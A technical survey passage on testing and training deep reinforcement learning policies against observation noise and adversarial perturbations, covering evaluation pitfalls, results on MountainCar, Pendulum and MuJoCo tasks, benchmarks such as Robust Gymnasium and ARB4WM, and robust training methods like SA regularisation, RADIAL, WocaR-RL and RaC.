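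Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from the attack's choice of direction. Uniform noise between −ε and ε is a poor match for FGSM because its root-mean-square size is only 0.58ε, while FGSM changes every reading by the full ε. A fairer control changes each reading by exactly ε with a random sign.

The tester should run this control with new signs at every step and again with the same signs throughout the episode, because persistent errors add up while independent ones largely cancel. Pendulum has only eight sign patterns and MountainCar four, so the tester can try them all. If an attack does no more damage than the worst fixed pattern, recomputing the error at every step has not made the attack stronger. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) uses similar controls. In its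 simple perturbations, the errors have the same sign as each reading, the opposite sign, one random sign shared by all readings, or a separate random sign for each.

The tester then runs gradient attacks with several objectives and random starting points, increasing the number of steps until the policy's return stops falling. Liu and colleagues chose 25 PGD steps because further steps made no significant difference.

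The tester then trains attackers against the finished policy, separately for each budget and from several random initialisations. If the policy filters its observations, the attack has to take the filter into account. In *ARB4WM*, JPEG compression and median filtering restored part of the lost return when the attack did not account for them, but much less when the attacker computed gradients through them.

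Reporting the lowest mean return over many attackers biases the result downward. Suppose 20 attackers are equally strong and the tester runs ten Pendulum episodes with each. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 102, as they do for the Stable-Baselines3 policy without observation errors, each mean has a standard error of 32. The lowest of the 20 means will lie about 60 points below the true value on average. To remove this bias, the tester can pick the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and measure its effect on another.

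With 100 episodes and the same standard deviation, a 95% interval is the mean plus or minus about 20 points. Much of the spread in Pendulum comes from the starting angle, so using the same starting states for the nominal and perturbed episodes gives a more precise estimate of the loss.

A designer needs to train several policies to measure how much the result varies between training runs, because running more episodes of one policy doesn't show this. If the policies' mean returns have a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for their average extends 1.24s either side with five policies, 0.72s with ten and 0.47s with twenty.

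The published result should include the nominal return, the full curve for each noise model, and the minimum return over attackers at each budget. It should also give the numbers of trained policies and episodes, with intervals. For the bounded noise models, a larger budget permits every error that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case return cannot rise with the budget. If the measured curve rises, the attack at the larger budget was poor, and the tester can reuse the attacker from the smaller budget. This rule does not apply to Gaussian noise, and a small amount of it can raise the return.

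### When the return hides the failure

Researchers often report the loss as a percentage of the nominal return, but that percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The following four policies all fail completely, but their losses range from 94% to more than 1,000%. A Pendulum policy that falls from −176 to −1,974, the return for a motionless rod, loses more than 1,000%. In discrete MountainCar, a policy that starts at −103 can lose at most 94%, because no return is below −200. In the continuous version, a car that stops reaching the flag loses 100% if it stands still and 206% if it uses full force until time runs out.

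For Pendulum and discrete MountainCar, measuring from the return of a failed episode solves the problem:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{R_{\text{perturbed}}-R_{\text{failure}}}{R_{\text{nominal}}-R_{\text{failure}}} .$$

This share is 1 when the errors do no harm and 0 when the policy always fails. In Continuous MountainCar, failed episodes can have different returns, so the fraction of episodes in which the car reaches the goal is more informative.

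In that task, a policy that has learned to do nothing also looks perfectly robust. Its nominal return is 0, and its perturbed return stays at 0 as long as the errors don't make it use force, so its measured loss is 0. Readers can spot such a policy if the nominal return is published next to the loss.

The reward rule also affects what a learned attacker does. In continuous MountainCar, an attacker trained to minimise the return is rewarded for making the car waste force, whether or not the car reaches the flag. A tester who wants to know whether observation errors can keep the car from reaching the flag should train another attacker whose only reward is a one-point penalty when the car gets there.

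### MountainCar under gradient and learned attacks

Russo and Proutiere measured how much return a DQN policy loses on discrete MountainCar under an L2 budget of 0.05. They ran 500 episodes for each row of the table. The last two columns are calculated from their figures and the failure return of −200.

| Attack | Mean return | Standard deviation | Best and worst episode | Share kept | Failed episodes, at most |
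|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −103.4 | 9.2 | −82, −115 | 100% | 0% |
| Gradient | −134.6 | 33.1 | −81, −200 | 68% | 20% |
| Learned, random exploration | −163.2 | 35.0 | −81, −200 | 38% | 47% |
| Learned, gradient-guided exploration | −173.6 | 30.0 | −85, −200 | 27% | 56% |

The policy kept two thirds of its margin over failure under the gradient attack but only about a quarter under the stronger learned attacker. Testing with the gradient attack alone would therefore have overstated the policy's robustness.

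The limits on failed episodes come from the spread of the returns. If a share p of the episodes end at −200, which is a distance k from the mean, they alone force the standard deviation s to be at least k√(p/(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

$$p\le\frac{s^2}{s^2+k^2}.$$

For the strongest attack, k is 26.4 and s is 30.0, so at most 56% of the episodes failed, assuming that the standard deviation covers all 500 episodes. The car still reached the flag in at least 44%, often slowly. The mean of −173.6 alone would not rule out a failure rate of more than 70%.

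The 10-point gap between the two learned attackers is about five standard errors, so chance variation between episodes doesn't explain it. However, Russo and Proutiere warn that the benefit of gradient-guided exploration depends heavily on its settings. Comparing several training runs of each attacker would show whether the advantage is reliable.

The size of the budget is also not entirely clear. They adopt the normalisation of Huang and colleagues, who multiply an L2 limit by √d, where d is the number of readings. If this applies here, a budget of 0.05 permits errors with a Euclidean length of 0.07 across MountainCar's two readings. In their tests on LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, some readings were not normalised. They suggest this is why the policy lost little until the budget reached 0.1.

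The losses at a budget of 0.07 (30% on discrete MountainCar and 13% on the continuous version) are hard to interpret. The 30% is inconsistent with the table, where a smaller budget of 0.05 lowers the undiscounted return by 58% (from −103.4 to −163.2). One reason may be that the 30% is an average over three DQN policies, and the attacker trained against only one.

Another explanation may be discounting, since several of their plots show losses of discounted reward. An episode of T steps has a discounted return of −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is −65 for 103 steps and −87 for 200 steps, so a policy that never reaches the flag loses only 34%. A 30% loss of discounted reward would therefore mean that the car almost never reached the flag.

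But the policies also repeat each action for four steps. If the discount applies once per action instead of once per step, complete failure is a 73% loss, and a 30% loss is moderate. The 13% loss on continuous MountainCar is also ambiguous. Discounting alone could explain it, because arriving 14 discounted steps later lowers the value of the 100-point reward by 13%, even if the car arrives every time. The comparison between 30% and 13% is therefore weak evidence that continuous actions make a policy more robust.

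The gradient attack had almost no effect on the continuous policies at any budget tested, but the learned attacker lowered their returns. Testing with gradient attacks alone would therefore have made the policies look safer than they were.

Russo and Proutiere also trained recurrent policies, which keep a memory of earlier observations, using a variant of DQN called DRQN. On both discrete MountainCar and CartPole, these policies lost less than the ordinary DQN policies, but the comparison used only one recurrent policy per task against three ordinary ones. The attacker also saw only the true state, not the policy's memory, so the recurrent policies may have faced a weaker attack than was possible.

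### Losses under Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise is easier to test because it needs no attacker, but the units matter just as much. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) added Gaussian noise to all four CartPole readings, using five training seeds and 100 episodes at each noise level. PPO's mean return fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at σ = 0.5.

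For the cart's position, a σ of 0.5 is about a fifth of the distance from the centre to the boundary. For the pole's angle, it is 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, and the episode ends at a tilt of 12 degrees, so the angle reading is nearly useless well before σ reaches 0.5. The policy probably still balances the pole for 160 steps because independent errors push the cart in both directions and partly cancel.

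Rodić summarises each curve by its area, divided by the nominal return and the range of σ:

$$\text{AUDC}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}\,\mu(0)}\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}}\mu(\sigma)\,d\sigma ,$$

where μ(σ) is the mean return at noise level σ. On CartPole, a recurrent version of PPO had the largest area. But its nominal return was 229 points below that of ordinary PPO, at about 270, and it was still 63 points behind at σ = 0.3. It was ahead only at σ = 0.4 and 0.5, by 121 and 132 points. The recurrent policy scored well on this measure because it had little to lose. The thesis is also inconsistent about the winner, since its conclusion gives the largest area to a policy trained with noise.

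Even without this problem, an area does not show the noise level at which return drops. Suppose one policy keeps its full return up to a noise level of 0.1 and then fails completely, while another declines steadily and reaches zero at 0.2. Over the range from 0 to 0.2, both have an area of one half. At a sensor noise level of 0.08, however, the first policy loses nothing, while the second loses 40% of its return.

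In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested PPO on HalfCheetah with noise of σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.15. The return fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell further for policies trained without noise than for those trained with the same noise. SAC also lost return under disturbances.

Kresse and Lampert tested a wider range of noise, from σ = 0 to 0.5 on normalised readings, in five MuJoCo tasks. They were designing policies for small, low-power chips, which calculate with whole numbers. Their networks round each reading to one of 8 levels on Walker2d and Ant, 16 on Humanoid, 64 on Hopper and 256 on HalfCheetah. They trained ten such policies per task with SAC and compared them with ten ordinary SAC policies, running ten episodes per policy at each noise level.

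At higher noise levels, the rounded policies matched or beat the ordinary ones on every task. Kresse and Lampert suggest two reasons. Rounding removes errors too small to move a reading to the next level. When an error does move a reading, the input jumps by a whole level, so training favours policies that act similarly at neighbouring levels.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rounding from that of network size. On Humanoid and Hopper, the rounded networks had hidden layers of only 16 units, and a smaller network may be less sensitive to noise even without rounding. The results also don't extend to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for readings close to a boundary between levels and push them across it. A plain gradient attack would miss this weakness, because rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere.

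*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested observation noise between σ = 0.02 and 0.1 on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. Its method adds a reward for trajectories that are easy to predict from their own past, such as a regular gait. Over 20 training runs with 30 episodes each, it had the highest average return under noise among the methods compared, including plain SAC.

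Part of this advantage existed without noise. When keeping Hopper upright, for example, the new method scored 933 and SAC 683. You et al. divide each return by that of the best method on the task, so a policy with a higher return without noise can stay ahead even if noise lowers its return just as much. In a separate test on making a simulated cheetah run, their method was about as robust to observation noise as SAC.

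A σ of 0.1 also represents a different amount of noise in these experiments than in Kresse and Lampert's, because You and colleagues add the noise directly to the observations, whereas Kresse and Lampert add it after normalisation. A reading that usually has a standard deviation of 5 would receive noise of 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

### Random and aimed errors on the same policies

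Comparing random with aimed errors on the same policy avoids most of these problems, because the units and the nominal return are the same. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* makes this comparison for three Atari games and three training algorithms. With an L-infinity budget of up to 0.01 per pixel, random noise caused no significant loss, while aimed errors from FGSM removed up to 100% of the return.

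The paper's main subject is a *universal perturbation*, a single error pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every observation. The attacker records one episode, copies the victim's value network and selects the recorded states in which the choice of action matters most. The attacker then searches for a pattern that changes the preferred action in 95% of those states or, for continuous actions, one that lowers the estimated value. On Atari, the stronger version cut the return by at least half in every test once the budget reached 0.004.

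The practical advantage of a precomputed pattern is speed. In Pong, the attacker has about 16 milliseconds between frames. FGSM takes one or two milliseconds, and adding a precomputed pattern takes 0.03 milliseconds. An earlier method that computes its pattern during the episode took more than five seconds, or hundreds of frames.

The robots Walker2d and Humanoid have sensor readings instead of images, so a universal perturbation adds a constant offset to every sensor, as an unlucky miscalibration could. On Walker2d, this fixed offset does more harm than FGSM at larger budgets, which is consistent with the scalar example, where a persistent error does the most harm.

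All the attacks in this test needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective on the two robots. The paper's explanation is that the attacks all lower the value estimate for the false state, which does not necessarily make the policy choose a bad action. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack removed most of PPO's return with a budget of only 0.075. The robots in the universal-perturbation test may therefore be more fragile than its curves suggest.

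Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to five training algorithms (PPO, DDPG, SAC and two related ones) on five MuJoCo tasks, with six random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. On HalfCheetah, even the simple, gradient-free perturbations lowered the return. The perturbation budgets ranged from 25% to 200%, so this result applies more to gross sensor faults than to small errors.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) compares disturbances to observations, actions and dynamics. The policies withstood action disturbances better than the other two kinds. This ranking depends on how the experimenter matches the sizes of the disturbances, since errors in angle and torque have no common unit. Algorithms designed for robustness did about as well as leading algorithms that were not.

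None of these experiments applies L0, L2, L-infinity and Gaussian noise to the same policies. The L2 losses come from MountainCar, the L-infinity losses from Atari and walking robots, and the Gaussian losses from CartPole and several sets of robots with different scaling. The losses therefore can't be used to determine which kind of noise is worst. Running all four noise grids on one set of Pendulum and MountainCar policies would show which is worst for those tasks, and would take little compute because each observation has few readings.

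### Robust Gymnasium and ARB4WM

Two benchmarks aim to make such tests easier to repeat. Robust Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, is a software package with more than 60 tasks from eleven collections, including MuJoCo robots, robot arms, tasks with safety limits and teams of robots. The user chooses a task and adds one or more disturbances:

- Observation disturbances change the readings or the reward that the learning program receives.
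- Action disturbances change the command on its way to the motors.
- Environment disturbances change the robot or its surroundings, for example the length of its torso, gravity or the wind.

Random disturbances are Gaussian or uniform by default. The user can also connect an adversary and set it to act at every step or only occasionally, during training, testing or both. Not every task supports every kind of disturbance.

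One of the supplied adversaries is a large language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state. Gu and colleagues compared it with uniform noise on PPO policies for the four-legged Ant. Both attacks kept the noise level between 0.2 and 0.8, and the language model reduced return more. Attacking every 100 steps did more harm than attacking every 500.

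Uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 has a mean of 0.5, so this control combines a constant offset with random variation, which makes it stronger than zero-mean noise. The experiment doesn't compare the language model with gradient attacks or attackers trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how close the model's attack came to the worst case.

Robust Gymnasium covers many kinds of disturbance. *ARB4WM*, published in June 2026, examines just L-infinity errors in camera images, but in more detail. It tests four versions of Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences of events. Dreamer summarises past images in an internal memory, which the policy uses to choose actions. The tests use ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld collection and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 20 runs per test.

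The benchmark includes random noise and five gradient attacks, each run with one step and with ten steps. Its score is the area under the return curve, divided by the range of budgets and by a fixed maximum (1,000 points or a success rate of 1). The table gives the scores for R2-Dreamer, the version with the best average on both collections. Without observation errors, R2-Dreamer scores 0.98 on MetaWorld and 0.93 on the Control Suite.

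| What the perturbation does | MetaWorld | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Moves the action distribution away from the original | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| Makes the actions more random | 0.468 | 0.381 |
| Lowers the estimated value | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| Shifts the internal memory | 0.597 | 0.391 |
| Makes the memory disagree with the model's prediction | 0.651 | 0.421 |

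Random noise can substantially reduce a policy's performance. Under this noise, Dreamer-Pro, the weakest of the four versions, fell from a success rate of 0.97 on MetaWorld to 0.63.

None of the five attacks was strongest everywhere. Across the 80 combinations of policy version and task, the attack that lowers the value did the most damage in 32, and the attack that makes the actions more random did the most in 28. A tester who used only the value attack would have missed the strongest attack 60% of the time. This directly supports reporting the minimum over several attacks.

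The published averages are less severe than that minimum because they include the random-noise column and average each attack's one-step and ten-step versions, although the weaker version doesn't measure the worst case. R2-Dreamer's published average on the Control Suite is 0.45, while the mean over the five attacks is 0.38. None of the five attacks plans ahead, so a learned attacker could lower the scores further. Scores are also divided by a fixed maximum, so a policy with a lower nominal return starts with a lower score.

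The benchmark also varies the timing of the attacks, on four of the Control Suite tasks and with budgets of up to 0.12. These are R2-Dreamer's scores:

| Perturbed frames | Random noise | Mean of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.515 |
| First half of the episode | 0.935 | 0.712 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.936 | 0.782 |
| Every second frame | 0.922 | 0.740 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.954 | 0.934 |
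| Every sixth frame | 0.962 | 0.953 |

Attacking every fourth frame did little more harm than adding random noise to the same frames, which suggests that three unperturbed frames in a row were usually enough for the policy to recover. Attacks on the first half of the episode did more damage than attacks on the second half, although both perturbed the same number of frames.

*ARB4WM* attributes this difference to the memory, which can retain the effect of a false image after the attack ends. But a policy without memory could show the same pattern, because a robot that falls in the first half still has to get up in the second, even if all its later observations are correct. Running the same schedules on a policy without memory would help separate the two explanations.

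## Training a policy to withstand perturbations

Most of the policies in these tests were trained only on correct readings. The simplest remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the readings during training. With no other change, the training algorithm then raises the average return under noise.

### What random noise teaches

The scalar system, where the policy multiplies its reading by a gain, shows the effect of such training. If noise in the reading is the only disturbance, the gain that keeps the state closest to zero over a long episode is about 0.098. Lowering the gain from 0.30 to 0.098 reduces the state's standard deviation under Gaussian noise of size e from 0.45e to 0.32e, but increases the shift caused by a constant error of size e from 1.2e to 2.05e. Training on noise therefore favours a low gain, which makes the policy more vulnerable to persistent errors.

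Random noise also differs from an attack within a single step. For example, one linear policy might put a weight of 8 on one of its 17 readings and ignore the rest, while another puts a weight of 1.94 on each. Gaussian noise changes their actions by the same amount on average, so training on it favors neither. An L-infinity error of 0.1 can change the first policy's action by up to 0.8 and the second's by up to 3.3.

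Gu and colleagues measured the benefit under the same Gaussian noise they used in training, so their result is little evidence of robustness to adversarial errors. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary PPO policy for Walker2d lost 3% of its return to random errors and 80% to the strongest attack with the same perturbation budget. Training with random noise can't help much when that noise reduces the return so little.

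Simply training a policy on attacked readings works badly. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO with a gradient attack on half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, these policies returned 174 and 6 with correct readings, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO, and on Walker2d both returns were negative. DDPG did better, but its attack-trained policies for Hopper scored 41 and 24 under the strongest attack, compared with 606 for ordinary DDPG. The robot probably fell so often during training that the policy had few examples of successful walking to learn from. Most later methods therefore collect episodes with correct readings and add a penalty, or train the attacker together with the policy.

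### Penalising the change in action

SA regularisation, which Zhang and colleagues proposed together with the SA-MDP, penalises the largest change in action that the budget permits. For a PPO policy with mean action μ(s) and covariance Σ, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr),$$

and training minimises PPO's own loss plus κ times this penalty. For each state, the expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the nominal and perturbed action distributions. Half of it, under a square root, is an upper limit on the total variation distance in the bound on lost return. One training step works as follows:

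1. The policy acts for 2,048 steps with correct readings, and PPO estimates each action's *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state.
2. For each visited state, the program estimates the largest change in the mean action that any permitted error can cause.
3. The optimiser changes the network's weights to lower the combined loss.

PPO repeats the last two stages several times on the same data. The budget starts at zero and reaches its full size three quarters of the way through training.

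For the linear Pendulum policy, noise within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can change the torque by up to 1.1. If the policy's random torques have a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ × (1.1/0.5)² = 2.42. Its slope with respect to the size of each weight is 0.44, so with κ = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the penalty alone shrinks every weight by 0.044, from (1, 8, 2) to (0.956, 7.956, 1.956). A penalty on the average effect of Gaussian noise would instead shrink each weight in proportion to its size. The L-infinity penalty tends to eliminate small weights that contribute little to control, while PPO's loss preserves the large weight on the sine, without which the rod would fall.

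DDPG outputs exact actions, so its penalty is the largest Euclidean distance between the nominal and perturbed action. For DQN, with preferred action a*, the penalty in each state is

$$\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\,-c\Bigr\},$$

which stops falling once a* leads every other action by c for all permitted readings. A policy that ever switches actions can't achieve this everywhere, because the Q-values are equal where it switches. Training can only move the switch to states where a wrong action does less harm. In MountainCar, a policy that switched at a slightly positive velocity, instead of at zero, would always push left from rest, and a small error could no longer reverse its first pushes.

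The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. A gradient search with added random noise finds a harmful error, but a worse one may exist. The alternative is to compute bounds that the network's output can't exceed for any permitted error. Training that lowers such a bound also limits the true maximum in the visited states.

### Bounding a network's output

A network with two neurons is enough to show how these limits work. Suppose it receives one reading x, the rod's angular velocity, and computes a torque u:

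$$h_1=\max(0,\,x+0.2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x),\qquad u=h_1-2h_2 .$$

The correct reading of 0 gives a torque of 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the reading can vary from −0.1 to 0.1, and the torque stays between 0.1 and 0.2.

*Interval bound propagation* passes a lower and an upper limit through each operation. Here h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and h₂ between 0 and 0.1. The lower limit on the torque combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, giving 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the upper limit is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. This range contains every possible torque, but it is four times as wide as the true range and includes torques of the wrong sign. It is too wide because the smallest h₁ requires a reading of −0.1 and the largest h₂ a reading of 0.1, so they can't occur together.

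*Linear bounds* avoid some of this error by keeping track of x. Within the permitted range, h₁ is exactly x + 0.2, while h₂ lies between zero and the straight line (x + 0.1)/2. Substituting the line for h₂ gives

$$u\ge x+0.2-(x+0.1)=0.1,$$

and substituting zero gives u ≤ x + 0.2 ≤ 0.3. The resulting range, 0.1 to 0.3, is half as wide as the interval one.

The true largest change from the correct torque is 0.1. The linear bounds also give 0.1, but the interval bounds give 0.3. The SA penalty for PPO squares the change, so the interval bounds would make it nine times too large. In deeper networks, this overestimate of the change can grow from layer to layer.

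Interval bounds take only about twice as much computation as an ordinary evaluation of the network, but Zhang and colleagues did not train with them alone because earlier work had found this unstable. They combined interval bounds with linear bounds. The combination takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary evaluation when implemented efficiently.

### RADIAL

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, chose interval bounds for speed. Their method, RADIAL, uses the bounds to calculate how large the training loss could become under attack, and minimises

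$$\kappa\,\mathcal L_{\text{nominal}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}} .$$

For PPO, the adversarial loss replaces the probability of each recorded action with the worst value that any permitted perturbation of the observation could give it. This is the lowest probability if the action was better than average and the highest if it was worse.

Suppose Pendulum's rod leans 0.1 radians, the linear policy's mean torque is −0.79, and the policy applies −1.0, which does better than average. An L-infinity error of 0.1 can move the mean anywhere between −1.89 and 0.31. At 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability density of −1.0 falls to 3.5% of its nominal value. RADIAL uses this low density in the loss. The next training step raises the density by moving the upper end of the range toward −1.0, so the policy becomes more likely to choose a good torque even when its readings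 are wrong.

For DQN, RADIAL penalises overlap between the possible Q-values of different actions and weights each overlap by the value lost by choosing the worse action. Suppose a MountainCar network gives a value of −60 to pushing right, −60.5 to coasting and −64 to pushing left, and errors can move each value by up to 1.5. Coasting can overtake pushing right, but pushing left cannot, so the SA penalty acts entirely on coasting, a mistake that loses half a point. RADIAL also requires a safety margin between the ranges of possible values, equal to half the difference between the two actions' values, and multiplies any shortfall by that difference. The penalty is about 1.4 for coasting and 4 for pushing left, so training concentrates on the mistake that loses more value.

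### Estimating the worst case, or training an attacker

SA regularisation and RADIAL consider each state separately. An error that barely changes the action can still be the first of several that cause a fall. WocaR-RL, which Yongyuan Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, accounts for later errors by training a second Q-function, $Q_{\mathrm{wc}}$, with the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\mathcal A(s')}Q_{\mathrm{wc}}(s',\hat a),$$

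where s′ is the next state and $\mathcal A(s')$ contains every action that a permitted error could trigger there. Output bounds supply an approximation of this set, and a gradient search finds the minimum. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and an attacker can trigger actions worth between 20 and 50, the target is 20.8. The ordinary target would be 50.5 if the policy's own choice is worth 50.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe the two terms that WocaR-RL adds to PPO's loss. One replaces the advantage with the worst-case Q-value, so a training step raises the probability of actions that remain good under attack. The other is the SA penalty, weighted in each state by

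$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a).$$

This weight is large where a wrong action could be disastrous, for example when Pendulum's rod is about to pass the angle at which the motor can no longer hold it.

Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to safety costs, with perturbations that change gradually over time. Their worst-case estimate takes a maximum instead of a minimum because the attacker tries to raise the cost. The printed training target has a minimum, which contradicts their definition and would underestimate the danger if the code used it. They report that the method reduced safety costs under such attacks by a factor of 190 in the best of their four tasks.

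ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) alternates between training an attacker and training the policy. It freezes the policy while the attacker learns to lower the policy's return, then freezes the attacker and updates the policy with the ordinary PPO loss on the observations the attacker has falsified. SA-ATLA uses the SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA uses PA-AD. According to Andam and colleagues, training a second agent roughly doubles the computation.

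A policy can also overfit to one attacker. If the Pendulum attacker always adds 0.1 to the sine, the policy can learn to subtract 0.1, which makes it more vulnerable to an error in the opposite direction. The next attacker may then learn to subtract from the sine instead, and training can alternate between the two errors without producing a policy that withstands both.

Andam and colleagues use importance sampling in Advis, a method that needs neither an attacker nor a second Q-function. It reweights episodes already collected with correct readings to estimate the policy's return under attack. Each weight is a product of probability ratios, one per step, so it can quickly become tiny or enormous. For example, a ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of 0.00003. Advis therefore uses short sections of each episode and estimators with lower variance. Andam and colleagues report better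 worst-case returns and faster training than with the existing methods they tested on MuJoCo.

### Bounds that connect the methods

In their other September 2026 paper, the source of the corrected bound on lost return, Andam and colleagues relate SA regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR-RL to one another. The corrected bound already justifies the SA penalty. For RADIAL they prove

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\substack{s\sim d^\pi\\a\sim\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}}}\bigl[A^\pi(s,a)\bigr]+\frac{2\gamma\max\lvert A^\pi\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})[s]\bigr],$$

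where A is the advantage and the visit frequencies $d^\pi$ add up to 1. The first term is RADIAL's adversarial loss without PPO's clipping, divided by 1 − γ. It measures the harm from wrong actions in the states the policy normally visits. The second covers the different states to which those actions lead, and it contains the quantity that the SA penalty reduces. This gives a reason to use both penalties together.

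The result for WocaR-RL has the same form:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\substack{s\sim d^\pi\\a\sim\pi}}\bigl[A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\bigr]+\frac{4R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})[s]\bigr].$$

However, by a standard identity, the first term equals the negative of the gap on the left. The inequality therefore bounds the gap by its own negative plus twice the SA bound, which rearranges to the SA bound itself. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the WocaR-RL term helps.

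Another, more useful theorem in the paper shows that an update raises the worst-case return by at least the average worst-case advantage of the new actions divided by 1 − γ, minus two penalties. One penalty grows with the effect of perturbations on the policy, and the other with the size of the update. Choosing actions with a high worst-case value therefore helps reliably only if perturbations change the policy's actions very little.

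### A weight that adjusts during training

All these methods need a weight that balances robustness against nominal return. Researchers usually try several fixed values. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint, which gives their method the name RaC. Two versions, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, limit the estimated gap C to a fraction η of the nominal return and adjust the weight λ after each batch of episodes:

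$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\nu\,[\,C-\eta\lvert J\rvert\,]\bigr).$$

When ν = 0.0001 and the limit is 300, an estimated gap of 500 raises λ by 0.02, and a gap of 100 lowers it by 0.02. The third version, RaC-Mono, uses the theorem on updates and requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

The estimated gap can be far larger than the real one. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is at most 100R, so a tolerance of 20% permits a gap of at most 20R. RaC-SA multiplies the mean total variation distance by 20,000R, so that distance has to stay below 0.001. For a Gaussian policy with one action, the attack could then move the mean action by only about 0.2% of its standard deviation. Few useful policies are likely to satisfy this, so λ may simply rise to its upper limit and stay there. If it did, the experimenters, who tried four limits between 0.05 and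 1, were in effect choosing a fixed weight again. A plot of λ during training would show whether this happened.

In practice, RaC also loses the strict guarantee because it omits the terms for the size of each update and replaces the largest possible reward with the largest one observed in the current batch.

### A test with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on three MuJoCo tasks, training every policy for two million steps. They attacked each selected policy with 2,328 attackers (432 Robust Sarsa, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD), using 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers. The larger number matters because the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often work poorly against another, as the importance-sampling paper found.

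Each attacker ran against the policy for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah, budget 0.15 | Hopper, budget 0.075 | Walker2d, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
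| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the SA penalty improved the worst return of RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every task, in some cases by thousands of points. The plain WocaR-RL row probably understates the original method's performance, because the paper defines WocaR-RL by its worst-case loss alone. According to the importance-sampling paper, the full method also includes an SA penalty weighted by state. The row with SA added is therefore closer to the original method, although its SA penalty is not weighted by state.

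A RaC method had the highest worst return on each task, but no single version was best on all of them. RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah, and RaC-SA did slightly worse than SA on Hopper. The RaC-SA results in the table match those for a tolerance η of 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d, the best of the three values tested for each task. With 20% on every task, the value that Andam and colleagues found most consistent, RaC-SA returned 4,435 on HalfCheetah, 1,226 on Hopper and 4,564 on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa. Plain SA returned 3,796, 1,363 and 803 under the same kind of attack, so most of the advantage on HalfCheetah and Walker2d remains.

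On Hopper, no method's worst return exceeded 1,487, less than half of SA's return with correct readings. The test can't show whether better training would help or whether a budget of 0.075 leaves a memoryless policy with too little information to keep hopping.

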